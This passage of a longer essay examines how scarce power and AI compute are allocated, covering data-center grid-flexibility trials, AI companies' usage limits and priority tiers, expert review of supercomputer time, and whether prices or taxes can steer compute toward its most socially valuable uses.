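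Ji and colleagues estimated what electricity prices would lead an operator to use some of these methods. They simulated a 400-chip data center running 150 jobs over five days and briefly raised the price. Changing when the cooling system ran was worthwhile at about $30 per megawatt-hour, and moving backfilled jobs at $30 to $300. Reordering or delaying other jobs became worthwhile at $600, but happened on a larger scale only above $3,000.

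The high figures make sense given how much income chips generate. One megawatt-hour runs about 480 GB300s for an hour, which would bring in $2,400 at $5 an hour each. The operator would lose that income by stopping them, so there is little reason to do so when power costs $100 or even $500 per megawatt-hour. Delaying the work costs much less if the cluster will have idle chips later, because the operator can do it then and still be paid.

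### The Phoenix test

In May 2025 a group of companies tested these methods on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, a model older than the H100, in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*. Most of these researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes Conductor, the control software used in the test.

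Every job had a label that limited how much Conductor could slow it.

| Label | Largest loss of average speed over three to six hours | Jobs with this label in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference that had to run at full speed |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Some other inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and some inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, fine-tuning and some inference |

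Two local utilities helped set the test requirements. The cluster had to cut its power by 25 percent over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours, and then raise its power again gradually without exceeding its earlier level. It did so on May 1 and again on May 3, when demand peaked on each utility's system. The researchers ran 33 experiments with a total of 212 jobs, and the cluster met its power target in every experiment without slowing any job beyond its limit.

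Before the test, the researchers had measured how each job's speed responded to a lower power cap. Small reductions slowed jobs only slightly, but deeper ones slowed them much more, and some training jobs slowed more than inference or fine-tuning. A simulator used these measurements to predict the effect of different combinations of caps, pauses and chip allocations. Its predictions of the cluster's power use were typically off by about 4.5 percent.

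The researchers tried two ways of dividing the cuts. A "greedy" policy cuts the most flexible jobs first, so that it affects as few jobs as possible. A "fair" policy spreads the slowdown over all flexible jobs according to how much each can tolerate. Greedy pausing disturbed the fewest jobs, while fair power capping kept average speed highest. "Fair" here refers only to the limits on the labels, so a job whose owner accepted a 50 percent limit bears more of the cut than one with a 10 percent limit, regardless of what either job is for.

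Colangelo and colleagues don't report an average slowdown, but their job mixes imply an upper limit. In one mix, 20 of the 32 machines ran Flex 3 jobs, six ran Flex 2 and six ran Flex 0. If every job had slowed to its limit, the cluster would have lost (20 × 50% + 6 × 25%) ÷ 32, or 36 percent of its output. Across the four mixes, this maximum loss ranges from 25 to 37.5 percent. The actual loss may have been well below this, since a power cap can reduce power by a larger percentage than it reduces speed.

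The 25 percent cut also applies only to the power used by the chips. The percentage cut at the utility's meter, which also counts cooling and other equipment, would probably be smaller. The researchers chose both the jobs and the labels, with advice from industry partners. In their four mixes, 56 to 100 percent of the machines ran jobs that Conductor was allowed to slow. The test shows that software can keep to such limits, but it did not measure how many paying customers would accept them.

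### Forty seconds' notice, or none

Later trials required faster and longer cuts. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes five days of tests in London in December 2025. EPRI is a US electricity research institute, and Nebius is the cloud company that owns the site. The cluster had 96 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and drew 130 kilowatts, about a thousandth of what a 100-megawatt data center uses.

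National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests, some with no warning. One request imitated a lightning strike in 2019, after which Britain lost two power plants within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost electricity. The cluster cut its power use by 30 percent within 40 seconds, and in another test by 40 percent in about a minute. A 10 percent cut lasted more than ten hours, and the highest-priority jobs still ran at 98.8 percent of their normal speed.

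The lower-priority jobs absorbed the cuts. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, explain that Conductor turned the existing job priorities in Slurm into tiers of flexibility, so a job's everyday priority also determined how well the software protected it in a grid emergency. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, in which a model processes stored requests and nobody waits for each reply.

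For live inference, the same researchers tried moving work between two 60-kilowatt clusters, one in Virginia and one in Illinois, with 80 H100s each. When they capped the power of the Virginia chips for three hours, traffic-balancing software sent about 10 percent of the requests to Illinois, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. The average wait for the first piece of an answer from Virginia grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

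A benchmarking program generated the requests, so the trial provides little evidence about surges in real traffic. Both sites are also in PJM's region. Moving work between them could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia, but it would not help PJM if the whole region ran short of power.

In June, the World Economic Forum (2026) expected a much larger test, a 96-megawatt flexible data center in Virginia using Emerald AI's software, to open later in the year. A site that size also has to coordinate its cooling with thousands of chips, which was much less of a problem at 130 kilowatts. In September, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded an alliance to promote flexible data centers (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). However, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that data centers and utilities were still looking for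 shared operating guidelines in June.

### Why flexible jobs may not give dependable relief

Field tests on hand-picked jobs cannot show how much of a normal fleet's work is flexible. Li (2026) examined this in September in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, using 185 days of records from 155,410 chips at the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The records list each job's type, its priority and how hard its chips worked, but not how much power they used. Li therefore used a model to estimate the whole fleet's power use at 55.8 megawatts, including cooling.

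Low-priority jobs used about 6 megawatts on average. Stopping them all would save only 3.55 megawatts, or 6.35 percent of the fleet's total, because the chips reserved for them would still draw 2.4 megawatts while idle. This saving assumes no other jobs move onto the freed chips.

The saving also varies from hour to hour, and a grid operator needs a cut that will last. Suppose stopping low-priority jobs would save 4, 3.5, 2.4 and 3 megawatts in four successive hours. A site could promise only 2.4 megawatts for the whole period, because it could save no more than that in the third hour. Li repeated this calculation for every starting hour in the records and found the cut that the fleet could have sustained in 95 percent of cases.

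| Length of the cut | Dependable relief | Overestimate from using the average share of flexible work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 megawatts | 17% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 megawatts | 25% |
| 24 hours | 1.95 megawatts | 47% |

In the same proportion, a 100-megawatt site could promise about 4 megawatts for four hours, far below the 25 percent cut in Phoenix.

Pooling several clusters helps because one may have plenty of low-priority work when another has little. But Alibaba's clusters tended to run low on such work at the same time, so treating them as independent would overstate the four-hour relief by 11 percent. Li could attribute only about a third of this shared variation to daily and weekly patterns and growth in capacity.

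Delaying newly submitted jobs added almost nothing. Li looked at high-priority training and offline jobs that had waited at least an hour to start, since the wait suggested they could tolerate some delay. These jobs averaged 0.008 megawatts, and in many hours there were none.

Su and colleagues also found little to gain from shifting start times. They simulated one day of an older Alibaba record, with 7,828 jobs and a demand of about 540 kilowatts. Rescheduling jobs within their existing waits could lower demand by 11 kilowatts for 25 minutes in the afternoon. If each job could also wait for as long again as its own running time, the cut grew to 32 kilowatts. The data center could not hold larger cuts for as long. With a shorter permitted delay, it could hold a 10-kilowatt cut for 340 minutes but a 20-kilowatt cut for only 120. Unlike the field tests, the simulation did not let jobs pause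 once they had started.

Postponed work also has to run eventually. Li estimated that after a four-hour cut of 2.32 megawatts, the fleet would need 10.4 megawatt-hours to catch up. That is about an eighth more than the cut saved, because jobs have to repeat any work lost since their last checkpoint. Catching up could take four and a half hours. A second request to cut power during that time would be harder to meet, and the extra demand could be a problem if the grid were still under strain.

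The gap between Phoenix and Alibaba comes largely from which jobs the software could control in each study. Li counted only jobs that Alibaba had already marked as low priority. High-priority training and offline inference used another third of the power that went to jobs, and power caps could slow some of that work if customers agreed, so the potential is greater than 6 percent. But Li also assumed that every low-priority job could stop on request, which nobody has tested. If only half could, the four-hour figure would fall to 1.16 megawatts. Another company's mix of jobs might also be quite different.

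This makes some official hopes look optimistic. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* suggests that British AI data centers could free up more than 2 gigawatts for the grid when needed, out of a little over 6 expected by 2030. The London cluster managed cuts at least that large, about a third, but with jobs that suited the purpose. Operators of a fleet like Alibaba's would have to persuade many more customers to accept slower service, or use batteries and generators.

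### Drug screening and entertainment images

For example, a 100-megawatt site with no batteries or generators might run three kinds of work and have to cut its power use by 25 megawatts for three hours.

| Work | Power draw | Largest permitted cut | Power it can free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inference | 40 megawatts | None | 0 |
| Training | 35 megawatts | 30% | 10.5 megawatts |
| Batch work | 25 megawatts | 60% | 15 megawatts |
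| Total | 100 megawatts | | 25.5 megawatts |

The site can comply, with half a megawatt to spare. A greedy policy would take 15 megawatts from the batch work and 10 from training. A proportional policy, which takes the same fraction of each allowance, would take 14.7 and 10.3. The choice matters more for smaller requests. For a 15-megawatt cut, the greedy policy would take all 15 megawatts from the batch work, while the proportional policy would take 8.8 from it and 6.2 from training.

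Even if the batch work screened molecules for possible new drugs and the live work made images for entertainment, the scheduler would cut the drug screening by about 60 percent and leave the image generation alone. It does not consider the purpose of the work, only that a label allows the screening to be delayed and a contract forbids interfering with the image generation.

This result may be the right one for society, even though it sounds perverse. If speed falls in proportion to power, the screening loses 1.8 hours of work, which the site might make up that night. A drug takes years to develop, so the delay would hardly affect the patients who eventually need it. If image generation were stopped instead, people who want an image now would get nothing, and many would have no use for it the next day. In a short power shortage, the loss caused by delaying a task matters more than the task's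 total value, and that loss can be small even for very valuable work.

Repeated cuts can add up to a larger loss. Walsh and colleagues suggest contract terms with a minimum availability of 175 hours a year. A 60 percent cut for that long would take 105 hours of screening from the project, and if the site is always full, the project never gets them back. In a chip shortage that lasts for months, a job in the lowest class might not run at all, and then society loses much more of the task's value.

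Tolerance labels can also go out of date. A laboratory might accept interruptible terms because they are cheap, then later start screening treatments for a spreading epidemic. The scheduler would keep slowing the work by 60 percent until someone changed the label.

To spare the drug screening entirely, the operator would need to cut the 25 megawatts from other jobs. Training could give up 10.5. The image service would have to give up the other 14.5, or 36 percent of its power, which would break the operator's promise to that customer. The software side would be easy, because an administrator could put the screening in Slurm's top service class, and Conductor already protects jobs from power cuts according to their Slurm priority.

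Someone would still have to know what the jobs are for, and a grid operator usually doesn't. *Refined Thompson Learning for Adaptive Bandits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that data center operators are often reluctant to reveal details of their workloads for privacy, security and business reasons. They typically share only broad information, such as total power use or how flexible a class of work is. The cluster's operator knows more, but a company that rents out whole machines may see only who the customer is, how many chips the job uses and the job's label.

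## Who already ranks computing work, and by what standard?

A company that serves its own AI models knows more about the work its computers do than one that rents out whole machines. It can see which plan a customer pays for, how much the customer uses and which product each request comes from. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had less compute than their customers wanted, and they used this information to decide which customers would get less. Public research centers have rationed supercomputer time for decades by asking experts which projects deserve it.

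### Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic sells its Claude models by the token or by subscription. Subscribers pay a flat fee for an allowance that resets every five hours. Flat fees suited earlier internet services because a heavy user cost little more to serve than a light one. With AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

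In July 2025 Anthropic announced a second usage limit, this one weekly, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. One customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands in model usage", according to an Anthropic post quoted by Willison (2025). Even $20,000 would be 100 times the plan's price. In an email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe copied to a web forum in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic also complained about people who shared accounts, resold access or ran Claude around the clock. It promised "a more equitable experience for all users".

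Fairness here means preventing a few people from using so much that service gets worse for everyone else. The weekly limit treats a reseller the same as a scientist who runs an analysis every night, since both use a lot.

In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits during busy hours. Subscribers used up their five-hour allowance faster from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, which covers the morning in New York and the afternoon in London. The weekly limit stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic employee, about 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to Pro, the cheaper paid plan, were affected most. On Max 20x, the most generous plan, only about 2 percent would notice a difference.

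The extra compute that arrived in spring also went to paying customers first. After renting Colossus 1 from SpaceX, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent, Claude Code, for paid plans and stopped reducing Claude Code limits at peak hours for Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes the changes as a benefit for "our most dedicated customers". From May 13 to July 19, the company also raised weekly limits by 50 percent for Claude Code, but not for chat or on free plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

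Anthropic then had to ration a single model, Fable 5. Demand after its summer release was much higher than the company expected, and Anthropic changed the terms of access several times within days. It settled on including the model in its Max and Team Premium plans at about half the normal usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to buy credits, with the first $100 free (Sood, 2026, *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*).

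AI companies give larger shares of compute to customers who pay more, and a doctor gets no more than a novelist on the same plan. Heim thinks the companies have chosen usage limits over higher prices so that "everybody gets the experience", though he expects prices to rise eventually.

A company that has sold usage allowances can't freely reallocate them. In November, a US judge let customers pursue key claims over Anthropic's advertisements offering Max subscribers "5x or 20x more usage", according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The judge dismissed other claims, and the ruling doesn't establish that the advertisements misled anyone. But if a company moved compute from entertainment to medicine during a shortage, subscribers who lost part of their allowance might bring similar claims, unless their contracts allowed the reduction.

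### Why OpenAI gave up video

OpenAI rationed compute by closing its video generator, Sora, a decision it announced on March 24, 2026. After launching in September 2025, the Sora app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had dropped 45 percent. The decision also ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI gave outside developers until September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

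When OpenAI shut down its Sora video app, a spokesperson cited growing demand for compute in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). OpenAI's finance chief has also said that the company passes up opportunities because it lacks compute. The fullest account of how OpenAI ranks uses of compute is Kantrowitz's interview with its president, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Two uses come first, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and Brockman said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those.

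Brockman gave mostly engineering reasons for ending Sora, though he also talked about choosing applications that would "help elevate everyone", which sounds like a standard of social value. Sora's models work differently from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI found it hard to develop both while compute was limited. It kept image generation, which is popular and runs on GPT technology. A teacher making videos for a class therefore had to find another supplier, even though people could still make pictures for fun. Sora's researchers went on to simulate the physical world for robotics, a field that OpenAI expects to matter later.

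Strategy and revenue are hard to separate in this case. Axios describes OpenAI as under pressure from Anthropic and Google and moving money and chips toward business products. If Sora's downloads had kept growing, OpenAI might have ranked it higher, regardless of its engineering.

A year earlier OpenAI had made the opposite choice. When its new image generator became a sensation in March 2025, the company took compute away from research to keep the generator running. Gizmodo reports that Brockman called this "sacrificing the future for the present". Heim mentions reports that about 60 percent of AI companies' compute goes to research and development. A rule that ranked only customers' requests would not affect that compute, including how much of it goes to the next model.

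### Priority for sale

Businesses that build on AI models usually pay by the token, and they can pay extra to have their requests handled first. Google's Priority tier costs 75 to 100 percent more than its standard price, and requests from other tiers never displace Priority requests. Its Flex tier uses spare capacity and costs half the standard price.

Google recommends Priority for customer chatbots, fraud detection and other work that a business can't do without. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* describes these requests as having the "highest criticality". But customers decide which of their own requests are critical, and they get Priority by paying for it. A game studio can buy it for its characters' dialogue, while a charity running a crisis line may be able to afford only Standard. Even for paying customers, Google limits the number of Priority requests and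 serves any excess as Standard.

OpenAI sells a similar service, which it renamed from Priority processing to Fast mode on July 30, 2026, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. Buyers get answers up to 2.5 times faster from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a steadier speed when demand peaks, according to OpenAI's *Prioritetsbearbetning för API-kunder*. Revenue is the standard in both cases, but the price also leads customers to sort their own work, because a company that pays double for everything has a reason to move its overnight reports to a cheaper tier.

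### How scientists compete for supercomputers

Supercomputer centers that serve public research consider what the work is for when they allocate computing time. The US Department of Energy's main program for allocating this time is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). It awards about 60 percent of the computing time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Researchers from universities, companies and government can apply, and the time is free if they publish their results.

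INCITE normally takes applications once a year, from spring to early summer. Applicants describe their scientific question, say how many hours they need, and explain why a smaller machine won't do. They also submit results from test runs, because a program that works well on ten computers may waste most of the capacity of a thousand.

In the technical review, staff at the two centers check whether the software can use the machine efficiently and whether the request for hours is realistic. Outside experts in each field separately judge the proposals' scientific merit and likely impact. The centers' managers then weigh both reviews and divide up the hours. They usually announce the awards in November, and the projects start in January. For 2025, they awarded hours to 81 projects.

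In a typical year, applicants ask for at least twice as many hours as INCITE can award. Rejecting some projects so that others can finish often makes better use of the machine than giving everyone half of what they requested, because a simulation that stops halfway may produce nothing worth publishing.

INCITE winners have to report on their progress, and multi-year projects need renewal. The centers can also take back unused hours. INCITE therefore has a check that a commercial priority label lacks, because a team that exaggerated its needs or promised results it couldn't deliver will face reviewers again when it next applies.

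The National AI Research Resource applies a lighter version of this process to AI. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, using government machines along with computing and models donated by companies. US researchers and teachers apply with a proposal of a few pages. Reviewers consider whether the project fits the pilot's aims, whether the team is ready and whether it has asked for suitable resources. Organizers then match approved projects to machines, and the researchers report on their work. The first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects.

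That round focused on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and later calls covered more fields. Officials therefore ranked broad purposes before any expert read a proposal. INCITE restricts topics less, so reviewers can choose a simulation of exploding stars over one of better batteries if they find the science stronger. Merit in this sense often overlaps with social value but isn't the same. Astrophysicists can judge whether a simulation will settle a dispute in their field, but that expertise doesn't help them compare the value of the result with that of cheaper batteries.

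### Supercomputers against COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, public need decided who got supercomputer time. The White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on March 22, less than two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. IBM, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation helped organize it. National laboratories, universities and technology companies volunteered their machines, and the group eventually had 43 members.

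Researchers anywhere could send a short proposal through one website. A committee of scientists and computing experts from the members judged each proposal's merit, its possible benefit against the disease and whether the team could start quickly. A second group matched the approved projects to machines. Applicants generally heard back within days, whereas INCITE takes about half a year from its deadline to the first job.

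The consortium received roughly 200 proposals and supported more than 100 projects. Teams simulated the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells, screened existing drugs, and modeled how droplets spread through a room and how infections spread through a population. In late 2020 the organizers began to favor work that could help patients within about six months.

How much the projects helped patients is unclear. They produced many papers and gave scientists a much better picture of the virus. But the vaccines came from other research, and the evidence that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives came from a clinical trial in Britain. Computer screening can suggest a drug, but laboratories and hospitals still need months or years to test it. The consortium shortened the wait for compute, but many of these projects faced longer waits at other stages.

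No one published a full account of what the consortium's computers would otherwise have done. Some had spare time, but research planned for others was delayed. A fair assessment of the consortium would subtract the value of that delayed work. The US government still thought the model worth repeating, and in 2021 it published a plan for a permanent reserve of computing power and experts for future emergencies.

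This ranking was easier than a general one would be. Almost everyone agreed on the goal, so reviewers only had to compare COVID projects with each other, not with cancer research or a tax office's software. The owners had volunteered their machines, so no paying customer lost a promised service. About half the applicants got computing time, which suggests the reviewers rarely had to choose between two excellent projects.

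### From hundreds of proposals to billions of requests

Expert review is cheap relative to large requests. If a project asks for a million chip-hours worth $2 each, and reviewers spend 30 hours on it at $100 an hour, the review costs $3,000, or 0.15 percent of the request's $2 million value. Even a small improvement in the choice of projects would cover that cost.

For a chatbot's answer, by contrast, one minute of human review would cost about 2,000 times as much as the compute. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can write about 400,000 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer uses the rack for 1/400 of a second. At $5 per chip-hour, that compute costs about $0.00025, while a minute of review by someone paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents.

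There would also be too few reviewers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's models produce perhaps 130 million tokens per second. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, that would be 11 billion answers a day. To spend a minute reviewing each one, Google would need 23 million people working eight-hour shifts.

Software can sort requests at this scale, and some already does. Heim explains that ChatGPT's Auto mode sends each question either to a powerful model that runs for a long time or to one that uses less compute and answers at once, depending on which the question needs. This saves compute for harder questions, but harder questions don't necessarily have more social value. A chess puzzle may need the powerful model, while a parent who asks which number to call about a poisoned child needs only a short, fast answer. Software can judge difficulty largely from the question itself, but social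 value can also depend on who is asking and why. The same request to summarize a chemistry paper might come from a vaccine laboratory or from a student avoiding homework.

Reviewers could instead judge a customer or project once and let its requests through for a year, much as INCITE approves projects rather than individual jobs. This would work best for the largest users. A laboratory that wants 20,000 chips for a training run could reasonably write a proposal, and a review would add little to its costs. A company with thousands of small customers could not have each one reviewed, so most of those customers would need a broad category or a default rank.

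Even for large users, commercial work would be harder to review than science. INCITE's applicants want free computing time and expect to publish, so they have good reasons to explain their work. A company developing a drug or a new AI model may not want outside experts, some of whom work for competitors, to read its plans. It can also rent chips elsewhere if one supplier ranks its work low.

Yearly reviews can also be too slow, because a chip shortage can ease before they award any computing time. The COVID-19 consortium's panel answered within days, but it had only about 200 proposals to read, all on one disease.

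## Do prices send power and compute to their most valuable uses?

Prices can sort billions of requests without reviewers, because each buyer decides whether a task is worth its cost. Scarce power and compute then go to the buyers willing to pay the most. Willingness to pay depends on what a buyer wants and can afford, and it leaves out the task's effects on other people. Social value includes those effects, so the two can differ.

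### What buyers know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that knowledge of what is needed, where and when, is scattered among millions of people, and no planner could collect it before it went out of date. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

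A software company, for instance, may know that its nightly tests could wait until Sunday and that a smaller model could handle half its queries. It has no reason to tell a rationing board either fact, because the board would then give it fewer chips. If its chip rent doubles, it saves money by delaying the tests and moving those queries to the smaller model.

Prices also reward people who free up or add capacity. High chip rents in 2026 gave developers a reason to sublet idle servers and suppliers a reason to build new clusters. A laboratory with a free allocation that it can't resell gains nothing by giving it up. Supercomputer centers can take back unused hours, but their managers first have to notice that the hours are going unused.

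*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, applies similar reasoning to the grid. It rejects the charge that data centers are "hogging" power, because that assumes other customers would put the power to better use. ITIF would rather speed up connections for hospitals, housing and data centers alike than restrict one kind of demand. This is a fair objection to ranking whole buildings by social value, but it doesn't show that the highest bidder's work is the most valuable.

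### Selling places in the order of cuts

Few customers want to watch a power price that changes every few minutes. In *Priority Service* (1987), the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson proposed that utilities let customers pay in advance for their place in the order of power cuts. Each customer picks a reliability r, the probability of getting power when it is scarce, from a menu that lists a price p(r) for each level. A customer who values the power at v expects a benefit of rv, so chooses the r that maximizes rv − p(r).

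Here is a menu with three levels. Customers pay for each megawatt-hour they order, whether or not it arrives.

| Reliability | Price | Net gain if v = $1,000 | Net gain if v = $5,000 | Net gain if v = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $400 | $2,400 | $9,900 |
| 80% | $700 | $100 | $3,300 | $15,300 |
| 100% | $2,700 | −$1,700 | $2,300 | $17,300 |

Moving from 50 to 80 percent costs $600 for an extra 0.3 of reliability, or $2,000 per unit, so only customers whose v is above $2,000 choose it. Moving from 80 to 100 percent costs $10,000 per unit. Each customer's choice therefore shows which range v falls in, and nobody gains by pretending to need more or less. If the menu offers every level from 0 to 1, a customer does best by choosing the level where v equals p′(r), the extra price per extra unit of reliability, so the choice reveals v exactly. When power runs short, the utility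 cuts the customers with the lowest reliability first. The outcome is the same as if the price had risen until enough customers dropped out.

A few priority classes provide most of the benefit of ranking customers by value. Suppose customers' values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and supply is equally likely to cover any fraction of customers. Two classes of equal size then achieve 75 percent of the gain that a perfect ranking would bring over random cuts, and three achieve 89 percent.

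Clusters could use the same idea to keep their priority labels accurate. If the "urgent" label is free, everyone has a reason to claim it. AI companies already charge for priority, and a public price for reliability in chip rental is starting to appear. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that the financial data company S&P Global launched 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips on December 1, 2026, covering both on-demand and interruptible service.

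Suppose on-demand chips cost $10 an hour, while interruptible ones cost $6 and are available 80 percent of the time. A buyer who values a chip-hour at v dollars expects to gain v − 10 from on-demand service and 0.8 × (v − 6) from interruptible service. These gains are equal when v is $26, so a buyer who pays for on-demand service probably values a chip-hour at more than that.

Customers have to choose a priority level before they know what a shortage will interrupt. A supplier that let everyone upgrade once the shortage began would have no low-priority customers left to cut. The v in the formula is only what a customer is willing to pay, so an advertising agency with a v of $20,000 will outrank a clinic with a v of $5,000, regardless of what each uses the power for.

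### The power price at which a chip should stop

For a data center that pays the market price for electricity, v depends mainly on what its chips earn. Once the operator has bought the chips, their cost is the same whether they run or not. It should therefore stop a chip when the electricity saved is worth more than the rent lost:

stopping price ($ per megawatt-hour) = 1,000 × rent per chip-hour ÷ kilowatts per chip

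A GPU that rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.5 kilowatts brings in $2,000 per megawatt-hour of electricity. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Six weeks later, the rental price of the newer B300 was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

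| Chip and rent | Power per chip | Stopping price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 (actual deals) | 1.28 kilowatts | $2,150 |
| H100 at $3.53 (advertised) | 1.28 kilowatts | $2,770 |
| B300 at $10.85 | 2.08 kilowatts | $5,210 |

The H100 power figure comes from SemiAnalysis, as cited by ITIF. It is based on an average draw of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and excludes the building's cooling. If cooling and other equipment add 20 percent to that draw, the stopping price in actual deals falls to about $1,790. The B300 figure is based on a 100-megawatt site running about 48,000 GB300s, a closely related product, and already includes the building's power use.

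Wholesale electricity costs about $50 per megawatt-hour on average. At that price, a B300 uses 10 cents of power an hour, or 1 percent of its rent. PJM caps its energy price at about $3,700 per megawatt-hour. An operator of H100s should stop them before the price gets that high, but the operator of a B300 would still earn about $3 an hour after paying for its power at the cap.

Idle chips keep drawing power, as Li's study of Alibaba's clusters showed. If stopping a job saves only 60 percent of its power, the B300's stopping price rises to about $8,700. Being able to delay a job lowers that price, since an operator that will have idle chips overnight may want to pause a job at a few hundred dollars.

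PJM made its own estimate for each kind of work in a May 2026 white paper. It used the compute heat rate, a measure that energy analyst Hans Royal had devised a few months earlier. New Project Media's *Hans Royal's Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth* defines it as the highest electricity price at which a workload still covers its other costs and a required profit margin. Royal's *PJM Just Cited the Compute Heat Rate* (2026) reports PJM's figures.

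| Kind of work | Highest power price it can bear, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Commodity AI tasks and contracted business jobs | $800 to $1,270 |
| Mid-tier inference | about $8,000 |
| Frontier AI | more than $50,000 |
| Blend of all types | about $6,300 |

PJM concluded that cutting computing is "generally unattractive for most AI workloads" under its current price cap. If the price could reach $10,000, operators would stop commodity work, mid-tier inference would be close to the price at which they would stop it too, and frontier work would continue. Data centers would reduce their demand in steps as the price rose.

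The order of these tiers is plausible, but the dollar amounts are uncertain. Royal's earlier *The Compute Heat Rate* put the blended figure at $3,270, about half of what PJM used. Royal's *The Good Citizen Paradox* (2026) says commodity inference can bear only about $250. Royal's *Demand-Side Data Center Dispatch Revolution* says no work stops at $1,000 to $2,000, though it puts the lowest tier at $800 to $1,270. These figures may conflict partly because they define the highest bearable price differently. Someone deciding whether to build a data center has to count the cost of the chips and a profit, but an operator facing one expensive hour has already paid for the chips and can tolerate a higher price.

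Other industries cut their power use at much lower prices. Royal reports that aluminum smelters shut down production lines at $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour, and that electric steel furnaces cut back at $100 to $160. In a market without other rules, a chip making entertainment images would therefore keep running at prices well above those that stop a smelter. Supporters of prices accept this because metal production can usually wait a few hours and the image customers are paying far more for the same power. Their argument is weaker when the amount a buyer pays poorly reflects what society gains.

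### Harm and benefit to other people

An external effect is a benefit or harm to people other than the buyer and the seller. Suppose three jobs each need 1 megawatt for an hour, but only 2 megawatts are available. Job A sends junk messages that waste recipients' time, job B plans delivery routes, and job C tests an antibiotic whose discovery would also help other laboratories.

| Job | Value to the buyer | Effect on others | Social value |
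|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | −$400 | $500 |
| B | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| C | $400 | +$150 | $550 |

If the power goes to the highest bidders, A and B run. Their buyers gain $1,500, but harm to others reduces society's gain to $1,100. Running B and C would be worth $1,150 to society, the most of any pair, even though their buyers would pay only $1,000 combined.

Economists' usual remedy is a tax or subsidy equal to the external effect, an idea that goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A $400 tax, charged on top of the power price, lowers the most A's owner will bid for power to $500, and a $150 subsidy lets C's owner bid up to $550. B's owner will still bid up to $600, so B and C get the power, at a price between $500 and $550. If a third megawatt became available, A would also run, because it is still worth $500 to society after subtracting the harm.

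Officials need to know how much A harms other people and how much C helps them, whether they set these charges or rank the jobs by social value. With charges, they can leave the private values of $900, $600 and $400 to the bidding, but to rank the jobs they need to know those values too. The external effects are usually harder to find out than the private values, though, because no one pays for them.

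Partial corrections can fail because C outbids A only if A's tax and C's subsidy together exceed $500. If A's tax is $400 and C gets no subsidy, A still wins because it bids $500 against C's $400. A also wins if the tax is $300 and C gets the full subsidy, since A then bids $600 and C bids $550. A tax that is too high, such as $1,000, would stop A from ever running, even on a mild night when the grid has power to spare.

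A utility can charge for some external effects without knowing what the electricity is used for. Soot from a power plant depends on the electricity generated, so the utility could charge for it by the megawatt-hour. This would discourage wasteful use and shift work to cleaner hours. But in the example, all three jobs use the same megawatt-hour and would pay the same amount, so A would stay ahead of C. To change the order, the charge would have to depend on the purpose of the work, which the power meter doesn't record.

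### Rich and poor bidders

Bids can also differ from social value because a dollar matters less to some buyers than to others. A well-funded start-up may pay $10 for a chip-hour it barely needs, while a public clinic with a fixed budget can't pay $5 for one it needs badly.

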